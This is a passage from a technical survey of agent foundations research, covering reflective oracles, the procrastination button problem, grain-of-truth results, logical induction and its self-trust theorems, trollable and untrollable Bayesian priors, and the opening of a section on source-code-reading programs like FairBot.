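A chain of such agents can still fail the button test. In an argument from 2015, agent n is a machine Aₙ that outputs 1 if the agent presses the button. A second machine, Bₙ, outputs 1 if agent n or a later agent presses it. Agent n submits the query (Bₙ₊₁, 1), then presses if the answer is 0 and doesn't if it is 1. If the probability of a later press is below 1, the oracle must answer 0, so the agent presses. If that probability is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer.

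Bₙ uses the oracle to draw a random bit that is 1 with the same probability that Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1. If Bₙ ran all the later machines instead, it might never stop.

1. Suppose Bₙ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does Bₙ₊₁, because Bₙ is at least as likely to output 1.
2. Agent n therefore presses for certain, so Bₙ outputs 1 with probability 1, which is a contradiction.
3. Hence every Bₙ outputs 1 with probability 1, and every agent's query is exactly at its threshold. The oracle may answer 1 each time, and then nobody presses.

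So every reflective oracle assigns probability 1 to an eventual press, but the agents press under some oracles and not under others, just as oracles can differ on the truth-teller machine. When the button grows more valuable over time, every threshold is below 1, and the same steps as for the 2013 logic show that each Bₙ outputs 1 with probability 1. The oracle must therefore answer 1 every time, so no agent ever presses under any reflective oracle.

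Fallenstein's suggested remedy, goals for which very late actions hardly matter, works in this example. Let a press in round n again be worth 1/2ⁿ, and let vₙ be the expected value of the situation in round n, in units of 1/2ⁿ. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth vₙ₊₁/2, which is at most 1/2, so every agent presses. The agents also could not consistently expect a press that never happens. If nobody pressed, v₀ would equal v₁/2, v₂/4, v₃/8 and so on, so it would have to be 0. Without discounting, the equations would be v₀ = v₁ = v₂ and so on, which hold when every value is 1, even though nobody presses.

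In discussion, one reader pointed out that the button also gets pressed if the first agent builds in an ordering of successors that can't descend forever. The falling depth played the same role in the parable of the thesis advisors. Another participant accepted that one can build agents that press the button, but said that such agents lack the trust in successors that made the problem interesting.

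### A grain of truth

The oracles soon helped with a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised in 1993. They had proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that meets this condition, because the best response to an uncertain opponent is usually more complicated than any strategy in the class.

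In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, some strategies cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, considered every environment that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. They proved that for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, a machine with the same oracle can compute an optimal policy. The worlds that such an agent considers possible therefore include worlds that contain such agents.

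The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and computable discount factors with a computable, finite sum. The discounting rules out the goal of having the button pressed at some point, no matter when. It also makes the proof possible, because rewards after a late enough round barely change the total. A machine can therefore calculate the value of each action to any desired accuracy and let the oracle break ties.

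Agents with a grain of truth can still fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and wins two thirds of the rounds. The second always shows heads and wins one third, although it could win every round by predicting the pattern. Each player's prior makes it very likely that departing from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments, and they never reach an equilibrium.

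The convergence theorem therefore requires each agent's expected shortfall from the best possible policy to tend to zero in every environment of the class. If the agents' policies are also oracle-computable, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent is within ε of a best response tends to 1. An agent can meet the shortfall requirement by using Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly picking an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acting optimally for that environment for a while.

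Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. A program lists all queries and assigns answers in stages. At stage k, it gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, then runs the machines in those queries for k steps to check that no answer yet breaks a rule. If it can't extend its choices to the next stage, it backtracks. Since each stage has finitely many options, the program eventually settles on its choices for each stage.

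Therefore, no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle it might be given. Otherwise, a machine could combine this ability with the search to compute deterministically how the limit-computable oracle answers a query about the machine itself. It could then output the opposite, so no answer from the oracle would be correct.

### Games that nobody knows in advance

The 2016 paper claimed without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's result carried over to its Bayesian agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their theorem covers computable, endlessly repeated games in which every player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' moves. Each player must choose optimally given a belief that assigns positive weight to every strategy computable with the shared oracle.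 Then, with probability 1, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium and stays that close. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

A second theorem drops the assumption that players know the game. It covers any computable game, including a single endless game that never repeats, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist. If they use Thompson sampling with suitable priors, the probability that any one of them is playing within ε of a best response again tends to 1. These strategies are computable in the limit.

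Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such class of strategies could exist. One, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomised one might make. Wyeth and colleagues refute this assumption for their class with another opposite-output machine. In round t, it consults the oracle about the t-th machine on the list of all machines and makes the move that machine is less likely to make. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one makes a different move from the opposite-output machine in some round.

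The assumption that all players share one oracle is harder to defend, as the paper acknowledges. There are many reflective oracles, and they can select different equilibria, so sharing one amounts to agreeing in advance on how to resolve every case of mutual prediction. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture.

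### Agents that predict their own next move

In most of these theorems, the agent plans as if it will control all its future actions. An agent whose hardware may fail or whose code may change has some reason to choose only its next action and predict the later ones. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with a reflective oracle, some policy does this and is among the policies the agent considers possible. They do not prove that this policy acts optimally.

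Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, tried to derive optimality from an assumption of self-trust. Under this assumption, the agent assigns at least 1 − δ times the true probability to every course of events that its own decision rule would produce in the true environment. Wyeth claimed that, in a deterministic environment, such an agent comes within any chosen ε of optimal if δ is small enough. For the agent to stay that close to optimal at all later times, the theorem also required geometric discounting and a single best action at every step.

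Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate actions it does not take. In the post's example, an agent on an island wants to be on another one nearby. It swims very well, but it is unsure what it would do in the water and might choose to sink. Suppose it stays put and is 99% confident that it will keep following its rule. Since following the rule means staying, jumping would be evidence for the remaining 1%, under which the agent may expect to drown. So it stays, and however small δ is, its confidence in its own rule gives it no reason to think jumping is safe. Wyeth thought that a special kind of "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem, but doubted that it is true as stated.

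### Predictors inside the world they predict

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to build a universal predictor that is part of the world it predicts, a problem Fallenstein and colleagues had left open. In both, an agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else.

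The first construction uses a new kind of oracle, which answers queries about whether the predictor itself gives the next bit a probability above p after a given history. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all machines that use this oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, and that in every universe of the class the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The existence proof requires each machine to fix a limit on its number of queries before it produces each bit, without consulting the oracle. As a result, the agents can plan optimally only for a fixed number of steps.

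The second construction uses ordinary reflective oracles. Agents can then plan without a fixed horizon, and agents with different priors can share an oracle. However, the oracle's arbitrary treatment of computations that never halt affects the predictions, unlike in the first construction.

Both convergence theorems assume only that the true universe belongs to the class, and neither requires self-trust. They concern predictions along the history that actually occurs, so the agent on the island could not use them to learn what happens if it jumps.

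Solomonoff induction, the classic universal predictor, mixes all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its forecasts are computable only in the limit, so a computable hypothesis cannot use them. An ordinary oracle with fixed answers doesn't solve this problem, because machines with that oracle still can't compute the best predictor for such machines. With a reflective oracle, hypotheses can use the predictor's forecasts, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows what this makes possible.

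In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary predictor can fail to learn even a pattern as simple as every even-numbered bit repeating the bit before it, if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits so that it kept giving some of the even-numbered bits a probability well below 1.

The reflective predictor does learn the rule. Its class includes a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. The predictor therefore gives every finite sequence at least some fixed positive fraction c of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. Since the odd-bit forecasts are identical and the hypothesis gives each even bit probability 1, the product of the predictor's probabilities for the even bits never falls below c. This is possible only if those probabilities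 tend to 1.

Kusum proves a more general theorem for computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit. If the process that generates the data respects the bounds, the expected sum of the squared distances by which the forecasts miss them is at most

(K + C)(ln 2)/2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted range with probability 1, even if the rest of the process is uncomputable. If K + C is 100, for instance, the forecasts miss the range by more than 0.1 fewer than 3,500 times on average.

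Kusum also constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. It is still unknown whether the standard reflective predictor has this property. Another result is a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, whatever its source. Suppose we take only the times when the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 lies between, say, 0.6 and 0.7, and give less weight to those near the ends of this range. If their total weight grows without limit, the weighted share of 1s among them ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it. Logical inductors have related calibration properties, and a program can compute their prices without an oracle.

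## Logical induction and belief under limited computation (2014 to 2018)

The probabilistic reasoners described so far either know every logical consequence of their beliefs or can consult an oracle. A reasoner running on a real computer can do neither, so until it finishes a calculation, it can be unsure of something that follows from what it already knows. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. A sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit isn't random and PA can prove which one it is.

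A coherent reasoner that is certain of PA's axioms is also certain of every theorem. But a program may have to act before it has worked out the answer to a question. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, mentions a program that has to decide how to treat an unfamiliar program before it can prove anything about that program's behavior.

### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

The first section used a liar-like sentence to show that no program can approximate a coherent distribution that gives PA's axioms probability 1. The same argument rules out any program that always halts and answers yes to every sentence PA proves and no to every sentence PA refutes, whatever it answers on the rest. Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences recursively inseparable.

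A computable reasoner therefore has to give some probability to logical impossibilities. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016), Abram Demski makes the stronger claim that the logically consistent outcomes have a total probability of zero in any computable distribution.

The usual response is to replace the single distribution with a sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., where Pₙ contains the reasoner's beliefs on day n. We can then require the sequence to converge to something coherent, but this does little to constrain the reasoner's beliefs on any particular day. A reasoner could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, correct itself only when the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit.

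### Two kinds of pattern

In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* described two things a good reasoner should do before it has a proof. First, it should notice logical relations. "This program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even if the program is too slow to run. Second, it should notice frequencies. If about a tenth of the digits of π seen so far are 7s, a reasoner with no better information should give a distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

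Garrabrant and co-authors had an algorithm for each problem. The first, inductive coherence, came from attempts to combine logic with probability. The second came from machine learning and treated the results of small computations as data for predicting large ones. Neither algorithm helped with the other problem, and MIRI reported that the two looked difficult to reconcile.

That September, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor obtained both properties from one condition in *Logical Induction*. They adapted it from an old argument that probabilities should be coherent because a bookmaker can extract money from anyone whose probabilities are not. Ruling out every such loss is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can win money from you. Garrabrant and his co-authors require only that no *efficient* betting strategy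 win unlimited money while risking a limited amount.

### Sentences as shares

In a hypothetical market, a share of the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ that day. The reasoner must buy and sell at the listed prices.

A deductive process produces a growing list of theorems. For instance, on day n the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on the list true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

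A trader is a program that chooses a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. This function must be continuous, so a trader can't buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one whenever it is 50 cents or more.

The paper gives an example of a trade. On some day "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. The cost is

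4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.98 = $2.47.

Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world, and the trader owes nothing on "1 + 1 ≠ 2". The trader then makes money whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it is true, the trader owes $1 on it and has gained 53 cents overall. If it is false, the gain is $1.53.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings has a lower bound but no upper bound, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days. If "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share every day. It would risk a limited amount until the sentence was proved, and gain 50 cents a day from then on.

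Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. After "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

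### How the algorithm finds prices

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the trades depend on the prices and the prices have to anticipate the trades. Take a single trader first, with a strategy T for the day, and let T(V, φ) be the number of φ shares it buys at prices V (negative if it sells). Adjust each price as follows:

new price of φ = V(φ) + T(V, φ), cut off at 0 and 1.

The strategy involves finitely many sentences, so the possible prices form a cube, and the adjustment is a continuous function from that cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs $0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

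For example, if a trader always buys one share of φ, the stable price of φ is 1. If it buys 0.5 − V(φ) shares, the stable price is 0.5, where it stops trading. But if a trader bought one share at prices below 0.5 and sold one share at 0.5 or above, there would be no stable price, because the adjusted price would jump from 1 to 0. The 2013 logic of Christiano and co-authors handled the same jump by leaving the reasoner unsure of the exact probability it assigns. Logical induction removes the jump through its continuity rule for traders.

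A program can't always calculate a fixed point exactly, but it can search through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n in any world. Over all days the trader gains less than $1.

The remaining step is to defeat infinitely many traders at once.

1. List all the efficient traders. Trader k starts trading on day k.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars in a plausible world.
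3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The weighted losses of all the copies add up to at most $2.
4. Each day, set the prices by the search described above, with the large trader as the opponent.

If an efficient trader exploited these prices, one of its copies would too. The large trader would then win a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the others, so its own gains would be unlimited too. But the search keeps those gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

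### What a logical inductor learns

*Logical Induction* derives many properties from the criterion alone. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every sentence converges. If a sentence's price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices P∞ are coherent, and they lie strictly between 0 and 1 for any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

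The most useful theorem concerns lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... for which a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. If PA proves all of them, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

The proofs may be far too long to find by day n. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each input, because a proof can trace the program's run on that input. From some day on, the reasoner assigns a high probability to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n, long before the run finishes. The paper compares the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A similar theorem for frequencies implies that the reasoner's probability for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10% if no efficient method predicts the digits better.

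This raised the question of whether such an algorithm could learn the analogies that guide mathematicians. In the discussion of Yuan's post, Benson-Tilsen answered that if two lists of hard sentences are matched one to one, and matched sentences usually have the same truth value, their prices will converge except where the algorithm can predict a difference. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can be matched sentence by sentence.

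### Knowing today's prices

The market algorithm is a program, so PA can talk about its prices, and sentences about prices are themselves for sale. The first self-reference theorem says that the reasoner knows its current prices approximately. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be an efficient list as before, and let a and b be fractions. For any efficiently computable positive margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

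- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ('a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b') > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ('a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b') < εₙ.

In the 2013 logic, the reasoner's errors about itself were infinitesimal, and the reflection principle could hold in only one direction. In logical induction, the errors are ordinary numbers that shrink over time. The reasoner accepts true descriptions of its prices and rejects false ones, but the theorem does not cover prices within δₙ of a or b.

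That gap leaves room for a liar sentence. For a fraction p between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma gives sentences χₙ with

χₙ ↔ Pₙ('χₙ') < p,

each of which amounts to "my price on day n is below p". The theorem is that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p.

To see why, suppose the price were below p − ε on infinitely many of these days. χₙ would be true on each of them, so a trader could buy it for less than p − ε and later collect $1. The trader would keep its strategy continuous by gradually buying less as the price rose towards p, and would limit the number of unsettled shares it held. If the price were above p + ε infinitely often, a trader could sell in the same way.

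With p = 0.8, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If the price looked more than 80% likely to be below 80 cents, traders would buy χₙ, and if it looked less than 80% likely, they would sell. The uncertainty is about distant decimal places of a number the reasoner is still calculating. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can look up the price and settle χₙ, and its later prices go to 0 or 1.

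### Consistency, up to any length you can compute

Let Con(m) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has m or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, then for every computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(f(n))) → 1.

The function can grow as fast as one likes. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because PA proves each of these statements separately by checking every text of the given length. These theorems can be listed efficiently, so the reasoner comes to believe each one by day n, even though the check might take longer than the age of the universe.

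However, PA neither proves nor refutes the general statement that PA is consistent, so the statement's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner that works with PA also comes to trust stronger theories such as ZFC in the same limited way, if they are consistent.

This isn't impressive by itself, as the paper acknowledges. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well, but it would also accept inconsistent theories until then. By contrast, if every theory on an efficient list is inconsistent, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

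### Trust in a later day's beliefs

Let f(n) be a day later than n, which a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Let Eₙ(X) be the reasoner's expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1, calculated as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n". Then for every efficient list of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ('P_{f(n)}(φₙ)') → 0.

This is close to van Fraassen's principle that present credence should equal expected later credence. Once the reasoner's prices are reasonable, it no longer prices φₙ at 40 cents today if it expects a price of 90 cents tomorrow, because a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow.

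A stronger theorem concerns what the reasoner would think of φₙ if it learned that its later price will be above p. One would like to say that the answer is at least p, or in terms of expected values,

Eₙ('φₙ is true and P_{f(n)}(φₙ) > p') ≥ p × Eₙ('P_{f(n)}(φₙ) > p'),

where a statement counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This fails for a liar sentence about the later price. Let φₙ be equivalent to "P_{f(n)}('φₙ') < 0.5", take p = 0.5, and read the condition as "at least 0.5". If the later price is at least 0.5, φₙ is false, so the left side is about 0. But the reasoner gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5, and hence gives "the later price is at least 0.5" a probability of about 0.5 too. The right side is then about 0.25, and the inequality fails by a wide margin.

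The actual theorem replaces the sharp condition with a gradual one. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. Then

Eₙ(w if φₙ is true, otherwise 0) ≥ p × Eₙ(w) − (an error that goes to 0).

For the liar sentence, the later price will be very close to 0.5. If it is 0.50001 and δ is 0.01, the weight is only 0.001, so the right side is at most 0.0005 and the failure falls within the error. The width δ can also shrink over time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the weaker theorem is also more desirable, because the reasoner should distrust its later self about a sentence that becomes false when the later self believes it.

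Löb's theorem has no counterpart in logical induction, for the same reason as in the 2013 logic. The probability assigned to 0 = 1 goes to 0, so the reasoner becomes confident of "if Pₙ('0 = 1') ≥ 0.1, then 0 = 1" without becoming more confident of 0 = 1.

### No deadline for becoming reasonable

All these guarantees are about the long run. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether they satisfy the criterion, so a logical inductor may assign 0 = 1 a probability near 1 for its first billion days.

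We also cannot calculate when the bad period will end. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any ε > 0, and return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if PA proves φ. We could then decide whether PA proves φ by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in parallel, looking for a price of at most 1 − ε after the day returned for that ε. The first search succeeds if PA proves φ, and the second succeeds if it doesn't, because the limiting price of φ is then below 1. Since no program can decide provability in PA, the supposed program cannot exist.

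The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and one can't direct it to a particular question, so someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it assigns probabilities to unrelated statements. The paper presents it as a theoretical ideal that practical methods might approximate.

### Endless deferral

The trust theorems compare day n with a single later day f(n). If f(n) is a million days away, the reasoner can rely on that day's beliefs without passing through the days between. But the theorems don't cover an endless chain of trust from each day to the next. With f(n) = n + 1, the daily errors go to 0, but they might shrink only as fast as 1/n, and then their sum would grow without limit. The theorems therefore don't guarantee the finite sum needed by a chain of agents with small losses at each handover.

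The button example shows that the gap exists. Let an agent press on day n exactly when Pₙ(later(n)) < 0.9, where later(n) is the sentence "the agent presses on some day after n" and Pₙ gives the day-n prices of a logical inductor over PA. What happens follows from the theorem about lists of provable sentences.

1. Suppose the agent presses on infinitely many days. Then every later(n) is true, and PA can prove it by calculating what the agent does until the next press.
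2. A program can write down later(n) quickly, so Pₙ(later(n)) → 1.
3. From some day on the price is at least 0.9, and the agent stops pressing. This contradicts line 1.
4. So the agent presses on only finitely many days. After the last of them later(n) is false, yet its price is at least 0.9 every day.

On those same days, the probability the reasoner assigns to "the agent presses within the next million days" goes to 0, since PA can refute each of these sentences by calculation. The same is true for any other computable number of days. The reasoner still stays at least 90% confident that the agent will press again at some point.

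This outcome is a little milder than the one in the 2013 logic, where the agent never presses. Here the agent may press a few times early on, before its prices make sense, and so complete by accident a job that needs only one press. But if the job requires pressing indefinitely, the agent would eventually stop.

### True statements that a reasoner must disbelieve

After the last press, "the agent never presses again" is a true Π1 statement, but the reasoner's confidence in it doesn't approach 1, which is the mistake. An obvious repair is to require that the reasoner's confidence approach 1 for every true Π1 statement, which is a weak version of the Gaifman condition. The reasoner would then become certain that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, if that is true.

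Will Sawin and Demski found a drawback of that requirement at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. Their report came out the next year, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the result. If a computable sequence of beliefs converges to certainty about true Π1 statements and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it assigns arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a computable test". One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

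A liar-like sentence shows how the conflict arises. Let pₘ(φ) be the reasoner's probability for φ on day m, with limit P(φ), and let S be equivalent to

"for every k ≥ 1 there is a day m > k with pₘ('S') < 1/k".

1. Suppose S is false. Then for some particular k, the probability of S is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
2. That is a true Π1 statement, so by assumption its limiting probability is 1. It implies that S is false, so by coherence P(S) = 0.
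3. Then the probability of S eventually falls below 1/k, which contradicts line 1.
4. So S is true. Its probability therefore comes as close to 0 as one likes, again and again, and since it converges, P(S) = 0.

The reasoner ends up certain that a true statement is false. This argument needs very little coherence. *Logical Induction* notes that a computable reasoner that is fully coherent in the limit can't satisfy the requirement at all.

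Logical inductors avoid the problem by assigning true but unprovable Π1 statements probabilities below 1. One can later assume such a statement and keep reasoning, because its probability never reaches 0 or 1 without a proof. The drawback is that the reasoner never fully rules out that PA is inconsistent, or that the agent will press the button again.

### Driving a Bayesian up and down with true theorems

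A logical inductor's prices don't change by Bayesian updating, which also matters for an agent able to rewrite itself. When a theorem is proved, a Bayesian replaces P(φ) with the conditional probability P(φ | theorem), while a logical inductor recalculates its prices to keep the traders from exploiting them.

In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski worried that an agent would notice if its later self were going to depart from Bayesian updating in a predictable way. Judging by its present beliefs, the agent would expect that later self to make worse decisions, so it would have a reason to modify itself to remove the cause. Demski wanted a Bayesian method for handling logical facts, which would remove this incentive. But such methods turned out to have a serious weakness of their own.

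*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which Demski posted in 2016, shows that somebody who chooses which theorems to reveal can push a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs up and down at will without saying anything false. The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. It assumes a computable probability assignment P that obeys the probability axioms for "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0.

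Let φ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem ψ has P(ψ | φ) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would be more than 50% likely given φ, and every refutable sentence less than 50% likely, because its negation is a theorem. Comparing P(ψ | φ) with 1/2 would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.
2. Since ψ is a theorem, so is φ → ψ. Show the reasoner a proof of φ → ψ.
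3. The update leaves every case where φ is false and removes the cases where φ is true and ψ isn't. The odds of φ were P(φ)/P(¬φ) and are now P(φ and ψ)/P(¬φ), which is at most half as much.

If φ starts at 80%, its odds are 4 to 1. If each theorem exactly halves the odds, the probability falls to 67%, 50%, 33%, 20%, and after ten theorems to about 0.4%. Showing the reasoner theorems of the form ¬φ → ψ raises it again. If PA doesn't decide φ, the probability can be lowered and raised like this forever.

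The post observes that people can react similarly. Someone may doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. The problem is that a computable reasoner will always have more such surprises to come, on both sides of every open question.

Demski had hoped to avoid the problem by having the reasoner update on "ψ is provable" instead of ψ. Its beliefs would follow a decidable logic of provability that includes both Löb's theorem and the soundness schema □ψ → ψ. The logic can include both because it doesn't claim that its instances of the schema are provable. But the post proves, again using recursive inseparability, that this reasoner is also vulnerable, though for a somewhat smaller class of sentences.

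A hostile teacher may not be a pressing danger. Demski was more concerned that a reasoner might mislead itself by looking for proofs in an unlucky order, and be badly wrong about sentences it could later prove or disprove. Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner was ignoring how it got its information. If you see only red balls from a pit of coloured balls, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether someone picked them at random or picked out the red ones.

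### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian method that resists this manipulation, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. The method gives the reasoner a definite but crude model of how theorems are generated.

The construction starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. It draws sentences from μ one after another and discards any that contradict those already kept by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can check for such contradictions, but not for every contradiction that could be derived using PA. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ appears somewhere in the infinite sequence of sentences kept.

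When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner treats it as the next draw. It updates on "the next sentence in the sequence is φ → ψ", which carries more information than "φ → ψ is true". As long as the sentences so far leave φ open in this limited sense, the next draw could be φ itself, with probability at least μ(φ), or its negation, with probability at least μ(¬φ). So the probability of φ always stays between

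μ(φ) and 1 − μ(¬φ),

whatever theorems the reasoner has seen. If μ(φ) is 0.01 and μ(¬φ) is 0.02, nobody can push φ below 1% or above 98% without settling it.

The probabilities also converge, whatever order the theorems arrive in. Suppose the theorems never settle φ. Some finite set of unsettled sentences includes φ and is large enough that μ rarely draws an unsettled sentence from outside it. Eventually, the theorems have established every logical relation within this set that they ever will. The reasoner then expects the sequence to decide φ before any relevant sentence is drawn from outside the set, so further theorems hardly change the probability of φ. The limit depends only on which sentences eventually appear. If these are all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent and gives each of them probability 1.

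Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the proof, pointed out that the bounds are weak. The values of μ sum to at most 1, so no more than 100 sentences can have a value of 0.01 or higher. For all the others, the bounds alone allow the probability to swing from below 1% up to 99% before it settles. The reasoner also never learns that someone is selecting theorems to mislead it, so after any number of one-sided theorems, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ.

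Unlike a logical inductor, an agent with this prior changes its beliefs only by Bayesian updates, so by its own standards it has no reason to replace its way of learning. But the 2018 post doesn't show that the prior recognises patterns ahead of the proofs, and the illustrated version still calls logical induction the gold standard for logical uncertainty. A follow-up from February 2018, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, looked for a version that draws programs instead of single sentences. An earlier prior that drew programs could give positive probability to certain infinite lists of sentences, which is impossible when the sentences are drawn one at a time.

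## Trust and cooperation between logically uncertain agents (2016 to 2026)

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from approving a successor that uses the same proof system. But it also guarantees that any such system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ, and since the 2010s researchers have used this to design programs that cooperate with each other. They have also tried to extend the idea to agents that reason with probabilities, and to prove that such agents would not modify themselves.

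### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. In Critch's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. But the program also defects against a copy with one extra comment, or against the same program written in another language.

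A program called FairBot is less rigid. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When FairBot plays against itself, each copy's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one would expect both to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in this case, and all gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

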